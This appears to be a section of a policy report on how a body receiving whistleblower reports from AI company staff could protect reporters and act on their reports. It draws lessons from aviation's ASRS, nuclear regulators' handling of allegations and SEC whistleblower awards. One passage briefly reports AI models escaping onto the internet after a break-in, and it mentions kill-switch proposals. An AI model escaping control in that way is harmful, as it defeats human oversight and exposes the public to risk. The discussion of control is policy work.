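ASRS works well when pilots make honest mistakes that the whole industry benefits from hearing about, but it was never meant for a manufacturer that hides a defect. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor readings. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. As a result of the deception, airline pilots' manuals and training did not mention the software.

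Between the two crashes, some American pilots used ASRS to report unexpected nose-down movements in the 737 MAX, and one complained that the flight manual was badly inadequate. But only people inside Boeing could have reported what its employees had kept from the FAA, and ASRS would have served them poorly. NASA could have sent Boeing or the FAA an alert, but it could not have demanded the company's messages. If NASA's analysts had thought a report described a crime, they would have had to forward it with the employee's name.

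Aviation therefore has a separate whistleblower law, a federal statute of 2000 known as AIR21. It forbids airlines and their contractors to retaliate against employees who report safety violations, and Congress explicitly extended it to aircraft manufacturers in 2020. The Labor Department decides whether the employer retaliated, under the procedures that S. 1792 would borrow for AI, while the FAA can investigate the safety problem. The leniency rules also treat concealment differently from error. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* explains that a manufacturer that fails to report a defect on time cannot confess later and expect immunity.

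The Right to Warn letter and the reported warnings at OpenAI were mostly about decisions by companies, so they are closer to the Boeing case than to the pilot's wrong turn. A copy of ASRS would handle only the smaller part of what AI company staff want to report.

### Guessing the source in a small group

De-identification works in aviation partly because so many people fly. A record that mentions a Boeing 737, a busy airport and the month of November could match thousands of flights, while one that mentions a cyber-risk test on an unreleased AI model might match only one team.

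Suppose 12 people at a company know a fact, and four of them have objected to it internally. The company then learns that someone has told a receiving body. If managers knew nothing else, each of the 12 would have a one-in-twelve chance, or about 8%, of being the source. But managers will remember who objected. If they assume one of those four made the report, each of the four has a one-in-four chance of being the source.

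That assumption may be too strong, since a person who kept quiet in meetings may be the one who reported. If managers instead consider each objector five times as likely to be the source as each silent colleague, the eight silent colleagues get a weight of 1 each and the four objectors a weight of 5 each, for a total of 28. Each objector then has a 5/28 chance of being the source, about 18%, and each silent colleague a 1/28 chance, just under 4%. If the report carelessly describes a meeting that only two of the objectors attended, the chance for each of those two may rise to one in two.

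An employer with a one-in-four guess at who made the report could not prove it in court, but could still leave the suspected person off the next project. It could also sideline all four objectors, and if only one person made the report, at least three of them would suffer for something they had not done. Whistleblower law should therefore protect people whom an employer wrongly suspects as well as the person who reported.

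Reporters are harder to identify when objections are common. If eight of the 12 had objected, a guess among them would have a one-in-eight chance of being right. Restricting information to fewer people, which a company may do for good security reasons, makes identification easier. Staff must also decide whether to complain to a manager first. An internal complaint gives the company a chance to fix the problem and may help the worker in a later legal claim, but it also makes the worker one of the few people the company would suspect of reporting. Confidential advice is most useful before that complaint, while the worker can still decide how to make it.

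### Submitting a report safely

A company can often find a source without reading the report. It can check which employees opened a document, who visited the receiving body's website from a work laptop, and who printed something late in the evening. OpenAI reportedly checked the personal phones of the researchers it dismissed in 2026. Before people start a report, the receiving body should tell them to use their own device and network, and not to open or copy files that the body could request from the company.

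The body could accept reports on paper as well as electronically. ASRS receives more than 99% of its reports electronically but still accepts paper so as not to exclude anyone, and paper would also suit an AI worker who distrusts every device they own. The body could store names separately from reports, encrypt both, and let only two or three people match them. Like ASRS, it could give each reporter a dated receipt. If the receipt were digitally signed, the worker could use it to prove what they reported and when, even after the body had deleted their name.

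A report's wording can also reveal who wrote it. The ASRS database keeps many pilots' accounts largely in their own words, which makes them vivid and useful for training. An AI company, however, has years of its employees' messages and excellent tools for comparing writing styles, so a receiving body should summarise reports in its own words before anyone else sees them.

### Waiting, and combining reports

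Delaying publication can help protect a reporter's identity. After some months, more people will have learned the fact, some will have changed teams or left, and managers may no longer connect a published lesson with a particular argument. ASRS separates urgent alerts from its slower public database, and an AI body could likewise send warnings immediately and publish lessons later.

Warnings would put the reporter at greater risk in AI than they do in aviation. From 2014 to 2023, about 63% of NASA's alerts concerned airports, air traffic control, navigation or other hazards to flight. When a pilot reports one of these hazards, the alert usually goes to the organisation responsible for it, which is not the pilot's employer. In AI, the organisation that can fix a danger is usually the reporter's employer.

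Combining reports from several companies protects reporters less than it may seem to. Suppose three developers have each shortened a test, and four staff at each developer objected. If the receiving body publishes a lesson based on one report without naming the company, each developer has about a one-in-three chance of being the one concerned, so each objector has about a one-in-twelve chance of being the source. But if the body mentions that it has reports from all three companies, every developer knows that someone on its own staff has reported, and the chance for each objector rises to one in four. If only one developer had ever shortened a test, it would recognise itself in the lesson. The body should avoid publishing how many companies its reports came from, and should publish a lesson only when it could plausibly have come from any of several companies.

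In the invented case, the receiving body could publish general advice that developers should state how many attempts they made in each cyber-risk test. This would not point clearly to anyone, but it would leave the danger unassessed, because nobody would have run the full test on a model that is already writing code inside the company. To get that test run, the body would have to ask about this particular model, and the tester would have to accept at least a one-in-four chance of being correctly guessed as the reporter. The tester also could not count on a waiver like the FAA's, because they ran some of the shortened tests deliberately, on their managers' instructions.

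### Anonymity and follow-up questions

NASA's analysts can telephone a reporter only until they return the identity strip, which is usually enough time for a pilot's account of a single flight. A report about an AI model may raise new questions for months. If the company replies that it replaced the missing attempts with a better test, the receiving body will want to ask the reporter whether that is true, but it can't if it has already deleted the reporter's name.

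A secure inbox like the EU AI Office's, or a lawyer acting for an unnamed client, partly solves this problem. But with an inbox, the body has to wait for the reporter to log in, and someone who is frightened or has lost the password may never do so.

For serious reports about one company, the body should therefore prefer confidential reports to anonymous ones, and keep the reporter's name until the case and any likely retaliation claim are over. This is much longer than NASA keeps names, and it gives thieves and courts more time to try to obtain the name. People who cannot accept that risk should still be able to report anonymously. The form should list the questions the body is likely to ask later, so that they can answer as many as possible the first time.

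## Investigating and acting on a report: the nuclear example

Even when a reporter's name is hidden, somebody has to find out whether the report is true and, if it is, make the company deal with the danger. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does both with reports from workers at nuclear plants, whereas NASA does neither with the reports it takes from pilots. The NRC licenses the plants and can inspect them, compel witnesses to testify, fine the owners and shut a plant down. Its *Management of Allegations* (2024) sets out what staff must do with the reports, which the NRC calls allegations.

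### From receipt to closure

To have an allegation accepted, a worker only has to claim that something is improper or inadequate in an activity the NRC regulates. Hawkins (2025), one of the agency's allegation coordinators, said in a presentation that the claim need not describe a possible violation. Any NRC employee can receive an allegation, and staff also look for allegations in newspapers and on social media. Staff do not accept information off the record.

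The NRC then handles the allegation in six steps:

1. **Receipt.** The employee who received the allegation writes it down and passes it to a coordinator within five days. They check whether it involves an "overriding safety issue", meaning an immediate or significant threat, which the NRC must respond to at once.
2. **Review.** An Allegation Review Board normally meets within 30 days. A senior manager chairs it, and the coordinator and at least one other responsible official take part. They judge how serious each concern is and decide who will look into it.
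3. **Acknowledgment.** Also normally within 30 days, the NRC sends the reporter a letter that restates their concerns, so they can see whether it has understood them.
4. **Inquiry.** NRC staff, the plant's operator or another agency looks into the concerns.
5. **Updates.** If the inquiry drags on, the reporter normally gets a letter at least every 180 days. The board usually reviews the case after six months and about every four months after that.
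6. **Closure.** The NRC tells the reporter what it did about each concern and what it concluded. If the reporter objects, the board meets again, and the NRC normally replies within 30 days.

The board has three main options for the inquiry. For a technical question, it can send NRC engineers to inspect the plant or review documents. If someone may have broken a rule deliberately or through careless disregard, it can involve the Office of Investigations, whose agents interview witnesses and collect evidence. Those investigations can take up to a year, and the office informs the Justice Department of the cases it substantiates. The board can also ask the operator to look into the concern and reply in writing. Combining these options often makes sense, for example by inspecting the equipment while agents investigate who signed the records.

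Most of the deadlines are for meetings and letters, while staff must evaluate the allegation as promptly as resources allow. They must either finish before any licensing decision the allegation could affect, or assess how much the open concerns matter and recommend whether to delay the licence. A receiving body for AI could make the same assessment before a model's release, but only if the law required companies to notify it of releases in advance.

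The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* gives these figures for the two most recent years it covers:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 268 | 261 |
| Reactor allegations substantiated | 26% | 18% |
| Concerns about other users of nuclear material substantiated | 56% | 39% |

The NRC closed fewer reactor allegations in 2024, and some of that year's concerns about nuclear materials were still open when it compiled the figures. An allegation can be true and still be unsubstantiated if the NRC confirms the facts but finds no safety problem, or if it has too little information to decide.

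### Treating fear of speaking up as a safety problem

The NRC also monitors whether workers are afraid to report. In its 1996 policy statement, *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns*, the NRC told companies that it expected workers to feel free to take concerns to their managers or to the agency. The reasoning is that if a plant's staff keep quiet, some faults will not be fixed.

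No regulation requires such a climate, so the NRC cannot cite a company for violating one. But it can send a "chilling effect" letter to tell a company that its workers appear reluctant to raise concerns and that it needs to correct this. In 2000 an investigation at the University of Missouri's research reactor identified no specific violation but confirmed that staff feared retaliation, and the NRC wrote to ask what the reactor's managers were doing about it. In August 2013 the agency sent a letter to the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. According to Power Magazine's *Safety Culture Scrutinized at U.S. Nuclear Plant*, one reason was a rise in allegations since 2010, including 19 about the climate for raising concerns.

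The NRC looks for such plants partly by counting allegations from people who work on site. The median in 2024 was three per operating plant. A plant with two reactors gets a closer look if its count is more than three times the median, and two plants exceeded that threshold. Quad Cities in Illinois had 11 allegations. Inspectors spoke to 179 people there and found the climate adequate. Saint Lucie in Florida had 20, up from four the year before. A team interviewed about 75 people in the plant's operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command.

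In another inspection at Saint Lucie that year, inspectors had interviewed 12 people from other departments and found that they felt free to speak. If the NRC had stopped there, it would have missed the problem. The same could easily happen at an AI company, where one safety team may be afraid while the rest of the staff see nothing wrong.

The NRC issued no chilling effect letters in 2024, even though it had confirmed the problem at Saint Lucie. It relied on repeated inspections, and one in March 2025 found no new problems with the plant's safety culture. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* shows that allegations about Saint Lucie from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025. Without the inspections, this drop would be weak evidence of improvement, since workers who have given up on reporting also make few allegations.

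Thompson (1997), in *Followup to the Annual Report on Allegations and Responses to Recommendations*, warned the NRC's commissioners about such counts. Three of the four plants staff had examined were cutting jobs, so worry about layoffs may have contributed to the allegations. Thompson suggested comparing the NRC's count with the number of concerns workers raised with the company's own programme. If workers take many allegations to the NRC but few to the company, they may not trust the company. A regulator could make this comparison for AI if companies had to tell it how many reports came through the internal channels that California's SB 53 requires.

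An AI body could send chilling effect letters too. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 wrote that their former colleagues were afraid to consult outsiders. A body with access to staff could interview those colleagues and ask the company to respond, without first deciding whether the dismissals were lawful.

### Sharing retaliation cases with the Labor Department

Nuclear workers who suffer retaliation can go to two agencies. The Labor Department can order the employer to reinstate them and make up their lost pay, if they complain within 180 days. That is twice as long as AI workers would probably get under S. 1792. The NRC can investigate and penalise the employer without waiting for the Labor Department to rule, but it cannot award the worker anything.

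When a worker complains of retaliation, the NRC tells the employer who the worker is, because it could not investigate otherwise. If the worker's account supports a reasonable suspicion of retaliation, the NRC first offers mediation. It aims for a settlement within 90 days of both sides agreeing to mediate, but the 180-day limit for complaining to the Labor Department keeps running. In 2024 the NRC made 18 offers, and eight led to an agreement to mediate.

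NRC lawyers check settlements for terms that would restrict the worker from reporting again. The same check would be useful for AI company staff, given the exit agreements OpenAI once used. If the terms are acceptable, the NRC does not investigate the retaliation. The worker gets a quicker result, but the agency never decides whether the employer did anything wrong, and colleagues may see no consequence for the managers involved.

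Workers who do not settle may wait a long time. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation claims it received in 2024, and most of those that warranted investigation were still open.

The NRC can also act before retaliation happens. If a worker reasonably fears retaliation and lets the agency name them, the NRC can warn senior managers that it is watching. A receiving body for AI could do this without new legal powers, although a warning from a body that cannot penalise anyone would carry less weight.

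### Millstone

The NRC's failures at Millstone, a Connecticut plant with three reactors, did much to shape its present rules. In March 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, was ordering a part for the system that cooled the pool of water holding Millstone 1's used fuel. He needed to know how much heat the system had to remove. According to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, he found that the plant's safety report did not contain the calculation. The company was putting 23 million BTUs of heat into a pool that it had analysed for only 8 million.

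Galatis wrote to a vice president in May 1993 and threatened to go to the NRC. The vice president set up a task force but thought Galatis's calculations were too cautious, since the pool had never boiled. The company hired outside consultants to prove Galatis wrong, but they agreed with him.

When Galatis took the matter to the NRC, he learned that officials had known about the practice for a decade. They considered it safe at plants whose cooling systems could handle the heat, but Time reported that Millstone's was not designed to. In June 1995 an NRC official visited the plant to discuss Galatis's concerns and met the company's team, but would not meet Galatis. A draft NRC inspection report also turned up in the company's files. Galatis believed the agency was quietly coaching the company.

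That August he petitioned the NRC to suspend the reactor's licence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant* reported his claim that for 20 years the company had moved all 580 fuel assemblies into the pool during planned shutdowns, although it had permission to move only a third of them.

In December 1995 the NRC demanded a review of every system at Millstone 1 and required the results under oath. In January 1996 it put all three reactors on its watch list. The company shut the second reactor in February and the third in March because of technical faults, and from July the plant needed the NRC's permission to restart, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC later fined the owner $2.1 million, then a record. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) reports that repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the company, and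 that several investigations traced the build-up of safety problems to workers' fear of retaliation.

#### How the regulator had failed

An NRC review group examined how the company and the agency had handled reports from Millstone since 1985. The agency had received an average of 42 allegations a year about the plant. Most had little safety significance, though many raised potentially important problems with procedures or quality control, and a few proved significant for safety. That mix helps to explain, but does not excuse, officials' neglect of the reports. The group found signs that NRC staff had seen allegations as "a necessary burden which detracted from more important responsibilities" (NRC (1996)). Staff had also reacted too weakly to claims of retaliation and coordinated poorly with the Labor Department.

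The company's main failure was that managers let these problems continue, even though its own studies had identified them since 1991. The NRC had substantiated many workers' concerns and cited the company for violations, but this had not led to lasting improvement. A receiving body therefore has to check that a company has corrected a problem before closing the case.

#### What changed

The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (October 1996) barred the company from restarting any reactor until it had a plan for handling workers' concerns and preventing retaliation. The company also had to hire an outside organisation, approved by the NRC, to oversee the plan. No one who had worked on the activities being overseen could join the oversight team. The team had access to the whole site and reported to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers could not soften its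 findings before the NRC saw them.

The order also required the team to encourage workers who brought it their own concerns to go to the company or, failing that, to the NRC. If a worker refused both, the team itself had to forward the concern to the NRC. Embedded evaluators, the outside organisations with continuing access inside AI companies, need a similar rule, although they should not urge workers to complain to the managers those workers are accusing.

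Thompson proposed that the NRC standardize its training, write clearer letters to people who report concerns, and analyze trends twice a year. Some of these remedies were already among the 47 recommendations of an internal review in January 1994. Thompson noted that earlier action on those recommendations might have prevented some of the failures at Millstone.

The results took years. In January 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers (1999)) was still advising the commissioners on whether to end the outside oversight. That April, the NRC concluded that the company had discriminated against a supervisor for engaging in protected activities. The NRC completed its response to Galatis's petition in July, almost four years after he filed it (NRC (1999)).

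From 2020 to 2024, the NRC received between one and four allegations a year from people working at Millstone. This is down from 42, but the older figure may include reports from outsiders, and one of the three reactors has since closed. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2010) shows that the agency had to change its process again after reviewing how it had handled reports about inattentive security guards.

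### The danger of asking the company

The NRC prefers to ask the operator about an allegation when possible and appropriate. The operator has the people, equipment and records at hand, and is responsible for running the plant safely. The NRC can also learn from the answer how the operator treats workers' concerns.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to this practice in a letter to the agency. It argued that someone who goes to the NRC probably has a good reason for not relying on the company, such as fear of retaliation or an earlier complaint that had no effect. A company also has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own managers. The NRC can compel people to testify and produce documents, which a company's internal investigators cannot do.

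The current rules meet some of these objections:

- Staff generally do not ask the operator if the question could reveal the reporter, unless the reporter accepts the risk.
- They also avoid asking if the allegation concerns senior managers or the people who would receive the letter, or if the question could spoil an investigation.
- They try to tell the reporter before they send a request, and the board considers any objection.
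- The request leaves out the reporter's name and identifying details. It asks the operator to explain how its reviewers were independent and how it chose whom to interview.
- NRC staff must verify some of the answer themselves.

Despite these safeguards, when there is an overriding safety issue, the NRC normally contacts the operator at once, whether or not the reporter agrees, and may reveal the reporter's name if necessary. It tells reporters early on about the limits of its protection, and a receiving body for AI should do the same.

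Inspections can hide a source better than questions can. When a worker reports faulty equipment, NRC inspectors may examine it without mentioning an allegation, and the agency normally neither confirms nor denies that anyone has made one. This works because inspectors visit plants anyway. An AI body could get similar cover from routine checks. Suppose it asks for the records of 20 safety tests a year, and only two of those requests follow a report. A company with no other information could infer only a 10% chance that a particular request came from an insider's report. If the body made requests only after reports, the company would know that every request came from one. Managers who know that a test was flawed will be more suspicious when the body asks for its records, but they still cannot be sure.

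An AI body should be much more reluctant than the NRC to send a concern back to the company. Many of the reports it receives will be about managers' decisions, and the NRC's rules treat that as a reason not to send a concern back. The body should normally get the records itself before questioning the company about what they contain.

### What an AI body could do with a report

Ganz and Koch argue that an agency with the power to act matters as much as protection for the people who report. Authorities in the EU and the United States already have some of the necessary powers:

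| Power | EU AI Office and Commission | California | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes, from providers of general-purpose models | The attorney general can subpoena them when investigating a suspected breach | Agencies such as the SEC can, under the laws they enforce |
| Interview staff | Can ask, but the AI Act gives no express power to compel testimony from staff | The attorney general can subpoena witnesses | Agencies such as the SEC can subpoena witnesses |
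| Test a model | Yes | No power under SB 53 | CAISSI tests models but has no general power to demand access |
| Warn other authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes, within confidentiality rules |
| Publish | Within confidentiality rules | Yearly summaries without identifying details | No AI-specific duty |
| Halt a deployment | Can restrict or withdraw a model on the EU market; power over purely internal use is doubtful | No power under SB 53 | No general AI-specific power |

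The main gap in the United States is the lack of power to stop a danger once it has been found. California's attorney general might prove that a company broke its own safety framework and win a penalty, but the model could stay in use. Only the bills before Congress would let the federal government block a dangerous model.

*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes two more proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu co-sponsors, would make frontier developers keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require them to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents.

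A June 2026 executive order also required federal agencies to design a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. A White House official said the agencies had finished it by the 1 August deadline, but the text was not public when the article appeared later that week.

Some useful measures need little new law. A body that can demand documents could ask a named executive to confirm the company's answer under oath, as the NRC did at Millstone. It could also agree in advance with other authorities which of them leads on each kind of danger. In 1996 a State of Connecticut council found that confusion over which agency should answer whistleblowers was causing delays.

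The NRC publishes allegation counts for each reactor site but withholds them for contractors and most smaller users of nuclear material, because a small workforce makes the reporter easier to identify. A receiving body for AI should likewise publish only industry-wide totals and keep its findings about any one company private until it can base them on records or its own tests.

### An emergency timetable

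The EU AI Office's three-month deadline for feedback is too long for an emergency. The Office may act sooner, but an incident could be over within days. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for four days, according to Lieu's office. The NRC's ordinary 30-day deadline would also be too long for an emergency, so it has a separate rule for overriding safety issues.

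The body should respond to a report quickly but begin with narrow measures, such as cutting a model off from the internet or requiring a person to approve the code it runs. These should lapse after a few weeks unless the body finds evidence to justify them. The body should not halt a model after every report, because at the NRC's 2024 rate for reactors, about four in five halts would follow allegations that it could not substantiate. A full halt should require a senior official's decision, and the company should be able to challenge it quickly.

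In the invented case, the tester has not seen the model do anything dangerous, so the body would have no good reason to expose them by telephoning the company straight away. If they had seen the model break into an outside system, it should call within hours and accept the risk. But the model is already writing and running code, so even without such evidence the inquiry cannot take three months. The body should also run more attempts than the company normally does. If the model succeeds one time in twenty, 60 attempts have about a 95% chance of showing at least one success, compared with 64% for the usual twenty. They would still catch a success rate of one in 500 only about 11% of the time. A workable timetable might be:

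| Time since the report | What the receiving body does |
|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | A technical expert asks the tester what the model can reach and who knows about the shortened test. A senior official decides how urgent the case is. |
| Within three days | The body demands records of many recent safety tests, so that the request does not single out this one. The company has four days to answer and must preserve its files. |
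| Within two weeks | If the records show the shortened test, the body questions the company about them without mentioning a report. It limits the model's access to outside systems and starts its own test. |
| Within six weeks | The body lifts the limits, requires a correction or halts the model. It warns other authorities if they need to act, and tells the tester what it found. |

No authority today could be sure of meeting this timetable. The EU AI Office comes closest, but its power over a model used only inside the company is uncertain. California's attorney general could get the records but not a new test, and CAISI would probably need the company's cooperation to run one.

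## Sorting reports and paying for them: the securities example

The NRC receives a few hundred allegations a year, so its boards can discuss each one. The SEC receives tens of thousands of tips about possible breaches of securities law, and its staff have to set most of them aside after a first look. The SEC also pays some of the people who send tips. Congress created the payment programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the SEC failed to act on repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

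### From tip to award

A tip that ends in an award goes through five stages:

1. The whistleblower describes the suspected breach in writing, usually on an online form. The SEC wants "specific, timely and credible" information, in the words of the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*.
2. A central office in the enforcement division reads the tip and compares it with what the agency already knows. The same office sorts complaints from investors and referrals from other authorities. All of these came to 53,753 in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).
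3. The office assigns promising tips to investigators, who can subpoena documents and witnesses. They may ask the whistleblower to explain a transaction or suggest whom to question.
4. The SEC settles with the offender or wins a case, and obtains a sanction.
5. If the sanctions exceed $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and anyone who thinks their tip contributed has 90 days to claim an award.

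The fifth stage takes a lot of work. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), lawyers in its Office of the Whistleblower ask the investigators what each claimant contributed, then recommend a decision. Lawyers in two other offices review the recommendation. A committee then issues a preliminary decision, which the claimant can contest, first within the agency and later in court.

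A whistleblower may hear almost nothing between the first stage and the fifth, because the SEC keeps its investigations confidential even from the people who prompted them. A receiving body for AI should instead send regular letters, as the NRC does.

#### How much the SEC pays

The whistleblowers in a case share between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. If it imposes a $10 million fine and collects $6 million, they get between $600,000 and $1.8 million in total. They get nothing if the SEC doesn't collect any money. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who identified key witnesses and helped staff prepare subpoenas. The SEC approved an award, but it had collected no money to pay it with.

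When the maximum award would be $5 million or less, the SEC presumes it should pay the full 30%. It pays more within the range for important information and continuing help, and less to people who delayed or took part in the wrongdoing. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower took part in the misconduct or profited from it. The penalty for delay is necessary because awards grow with the fine, so a whistleblower could otherwise earn more by letting a fraud grow before reporting it.

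Whistleblowers must also come forward before investigators ask them about the subject. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* reports on a man who told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme but did not tell the SEC until its investigation was well under way. A federal appeals court upheld the SEC's decision to pay him nothing in 2026.

Compliance officers and auditors face stricter rules, because their employers already pay them to find wrongdoing. They generally have to wait 120 days after the company learns of the problem, unless they need to prevent serious harm to investors. Beri and Baker suggest that an AI programme might also treat auditors differently. Lawmakers should be careful about extending this to safety testers, who resemble compliance officers but are also the people most likely to know about a bad test. A company could also release a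 model well within 120 days.

#### Anonymous tips

A person can file anonymously and still claim an award if a lawyer submits the tip. The lawyer checks the person's identity and passes on the investigators' questions. The person stays anonymous to the SEC during the investigation, then gives it their name in confidence before it pays the award.

Securities whistleblowers can usually afford a lawyer because the lawyer takes a share of any award and charges nothing if there is none. If a report about AI cannot lead to an award, lawyers have no such financial reason to take it on, so the receiving body would have to pay for the lawyer or rely on charities.

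Announcing an award can expose the person who reported. The SEC removes the award percentage, the name of the case and other clues from the orders it publishes. Those redactions would not be enough in an industry with a handful of companies. If an AI body announced an award a year after the only large fine, the fined company would know that one of its own people had made a report. The body could instead publish award totals covering several years at a time.

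### Rule 21F-17 and OpenAI's agreements

The SEC brought its first case under Rule 21F-17, its ban on impeding reports to the agency, in 2015. The engineering company KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could be fired for discussing their interviews without permission from the company's lawyers. The SEC knew of no one the warning had kept from reporting, but KBR still paid $130,000 and changed the warning's wording.

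By September 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reports, 11 of them in the previous twelve months. J.P. Morgan Securities paid the largest penalty, $18 million, over settlement agreements that made it harder for hundreds of clients to report to the SEC. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, an energy company, paid $225,000 over exit agreements that let former staff contact the SEC but made them give up any award.

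OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC in 2024 about similar terms. National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025), an article that argues for new legislation, lists four objections to the agreements:

- They forbade criticism of the company without an exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
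- Staff had to keep the agreements secret, even though, according to the complaint, the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the awards that Congress created to encourage reporting.

OpenAI says it has fixed its agreements. The consent requirement looks the most harmful of the four, because employees who asked the company for permission to report it would identify themselves before the SEC knew anything.

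Rule 21F-17 protects only reports to the SEC, so AI company staff would also need the similar ban that Gitau and colleagues propose.

### The SEC's figures

Whistleblower tips rose from 12,322 in fiscal 2022 to 24,980 in fiscal 2024, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). Much of the increase came from two people. *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, an analysis by the law firm Carlton Fields, separates their tips from everyone else's.

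| Fiscal year, ending 30 September | Whistleblower tips | Tips from the two most prolific filers | People who received awards | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | About 7,000 | 68 | Almost $600 million |
| 2024 | About 24,980 | Over 14,000 | 47 | Over $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | 48 | Over $60 million |

Excluding tips from those two people, the SEC received about 11,000 in each of 2023 and 2024, which led Carlton Fields to suggest that the programme was levelling off. The count on the same basis rose to about 15,000 in 2025, so the pause in growth may have been brief.

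In fiscal 2026 the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). Smoak's law firm represents whistleblowers.

Comparing one year's awards with its tips cannot show what share of the tips was sound. Beri and Baker compare the 47 award recipients in 2024 with that year's 24,980 tips to show how many tips are unhelpful. This is too harsh, because most awards are for tips from earlier years. A true tip can also go unrewarded because it led to a sanction below $1 million or helped a different agency, or because the person who sent it never claimed an award.

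### Why good screening still passes weak reports

Suppose a receiving body gets 1,000 reports, of which 10% are sound. Its screeners pass 90% of the sound reports and 20% of the unsound ones to investigators.

| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Passed to investigators | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Set aside | 10 | 720 | 730 |

Only one in three of the reports that reach investigators is sound, even though the screeners have done well, because unsound reports outnumbered sound ones nine to one before screening. The NRC substantiated 18% of reactor allegations in 2024. If 18% of these reports were sound, about half of those that passed the same screening would be sound.

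A second, independent check with the same accuracy would leave 81 sound reports and 36 unsound ones. Investigators would waste much less time, but the body would lose 19 of the 100 sound reports instead of 10.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed report could do. The body would have to investigate all 730 rejected reports to find the 10 sound ones, or 73 inquiries for each. That would be a poor use of money for minor securities fraud, but it might be justified if a missed report could leave a dangerous model in use.

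An AI body probably wouldn't face this choice often, because few people work on safety at frontier developers. If it received 30 reports a year and three were sound, the first screening would have a 27% chance of discarding at least one sound report. Its experts could look into all 30 instead. They would then use triage to decide which to look at first, based on how much harm the danger could do, how soon, and whether anyone can still prevent it. The size of the fine the company might face shouldn't affect the order.

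The body needs a plan for handling a very large number of reports. Two people sent the SEC more than half of its tips in 2024, and anyone can now use a language model to write hundreds of plausible technical reports in an afternoon. The body could group reports by author and ask for some proof of a connection with the company. It shouldn't ignore someone merely because they write often, since a later report may be sound even if the earlier ones weren't.

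### Evidence that rewards work

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, is the best-known study of who uncovers corporate fraud. It covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees uncovered 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The employees' share was 41% in healthcare and 14% in other industries.

The paper attributes much of that gap to the False Claims Act. This law lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. Healthcare companies bill the government heavily, so their staff have a better chance of earning a reward. But healthcare differs from other industries in many other ways, which may explain some of the gap.

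*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) came closer to isolating the effect of money by comparing False Claims Act suits where the courts made generous rewards more likely with suits where they made them less likely. Higher expected rewards led to more suits. The government also investigated the suits for longer, and joined and settled larger shares of them. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

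Rewards may also prevent fraud. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis studied how much Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, spent on certain treatments after whistleblowers sued over them. He estimated that suits with $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare almost $19 billion by deterring further fraud. The estimate depends on what spending would have been without the suits, which nobody can observe.

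#### Whether payment weakens moral motives

Almost all of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had a moral motive, and money was a possible motive for only eight. A reward could do harm if it made such people feel like mercenaries or made their colleagues see them that way.

In a laboratory experiment, *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo tested how rewards and social judgment affect reporting. Participants could report a colleague whose rule-breaking benefited the firm but harmed the public. In some versions they could earn a reward, and in some they knew that other people would judge their choice. Rewards made reporting much more common and did little to weaken the effect of social approval. However, the prospect of judgment discouraged reporting when the public did not understand the harm. This is worrying for AI, where few outsiders can tell why a shortened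 test matters.

In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel presented more than 2,000 employees with hypothetical cases of misconduct and different legal incentives to report it. They found that offering money can reduce reporting. When people see the conduct as seriously wrong, a sense of duty may be enough, and a small payment can make reporting look like a bad deal. But the respondents were not risking their jobs, so their answers may understate how much money matters.

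Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that rewards increased reporting overall but that the evidence on moral motives was mixed. They conclude that the benefits of rewards probably outweigh the drawbacks. The evidence supports that conclusion for fraud, where a successful case recovers money. There is much less evidence for reports of danger, and none of these studies examined AI companies.

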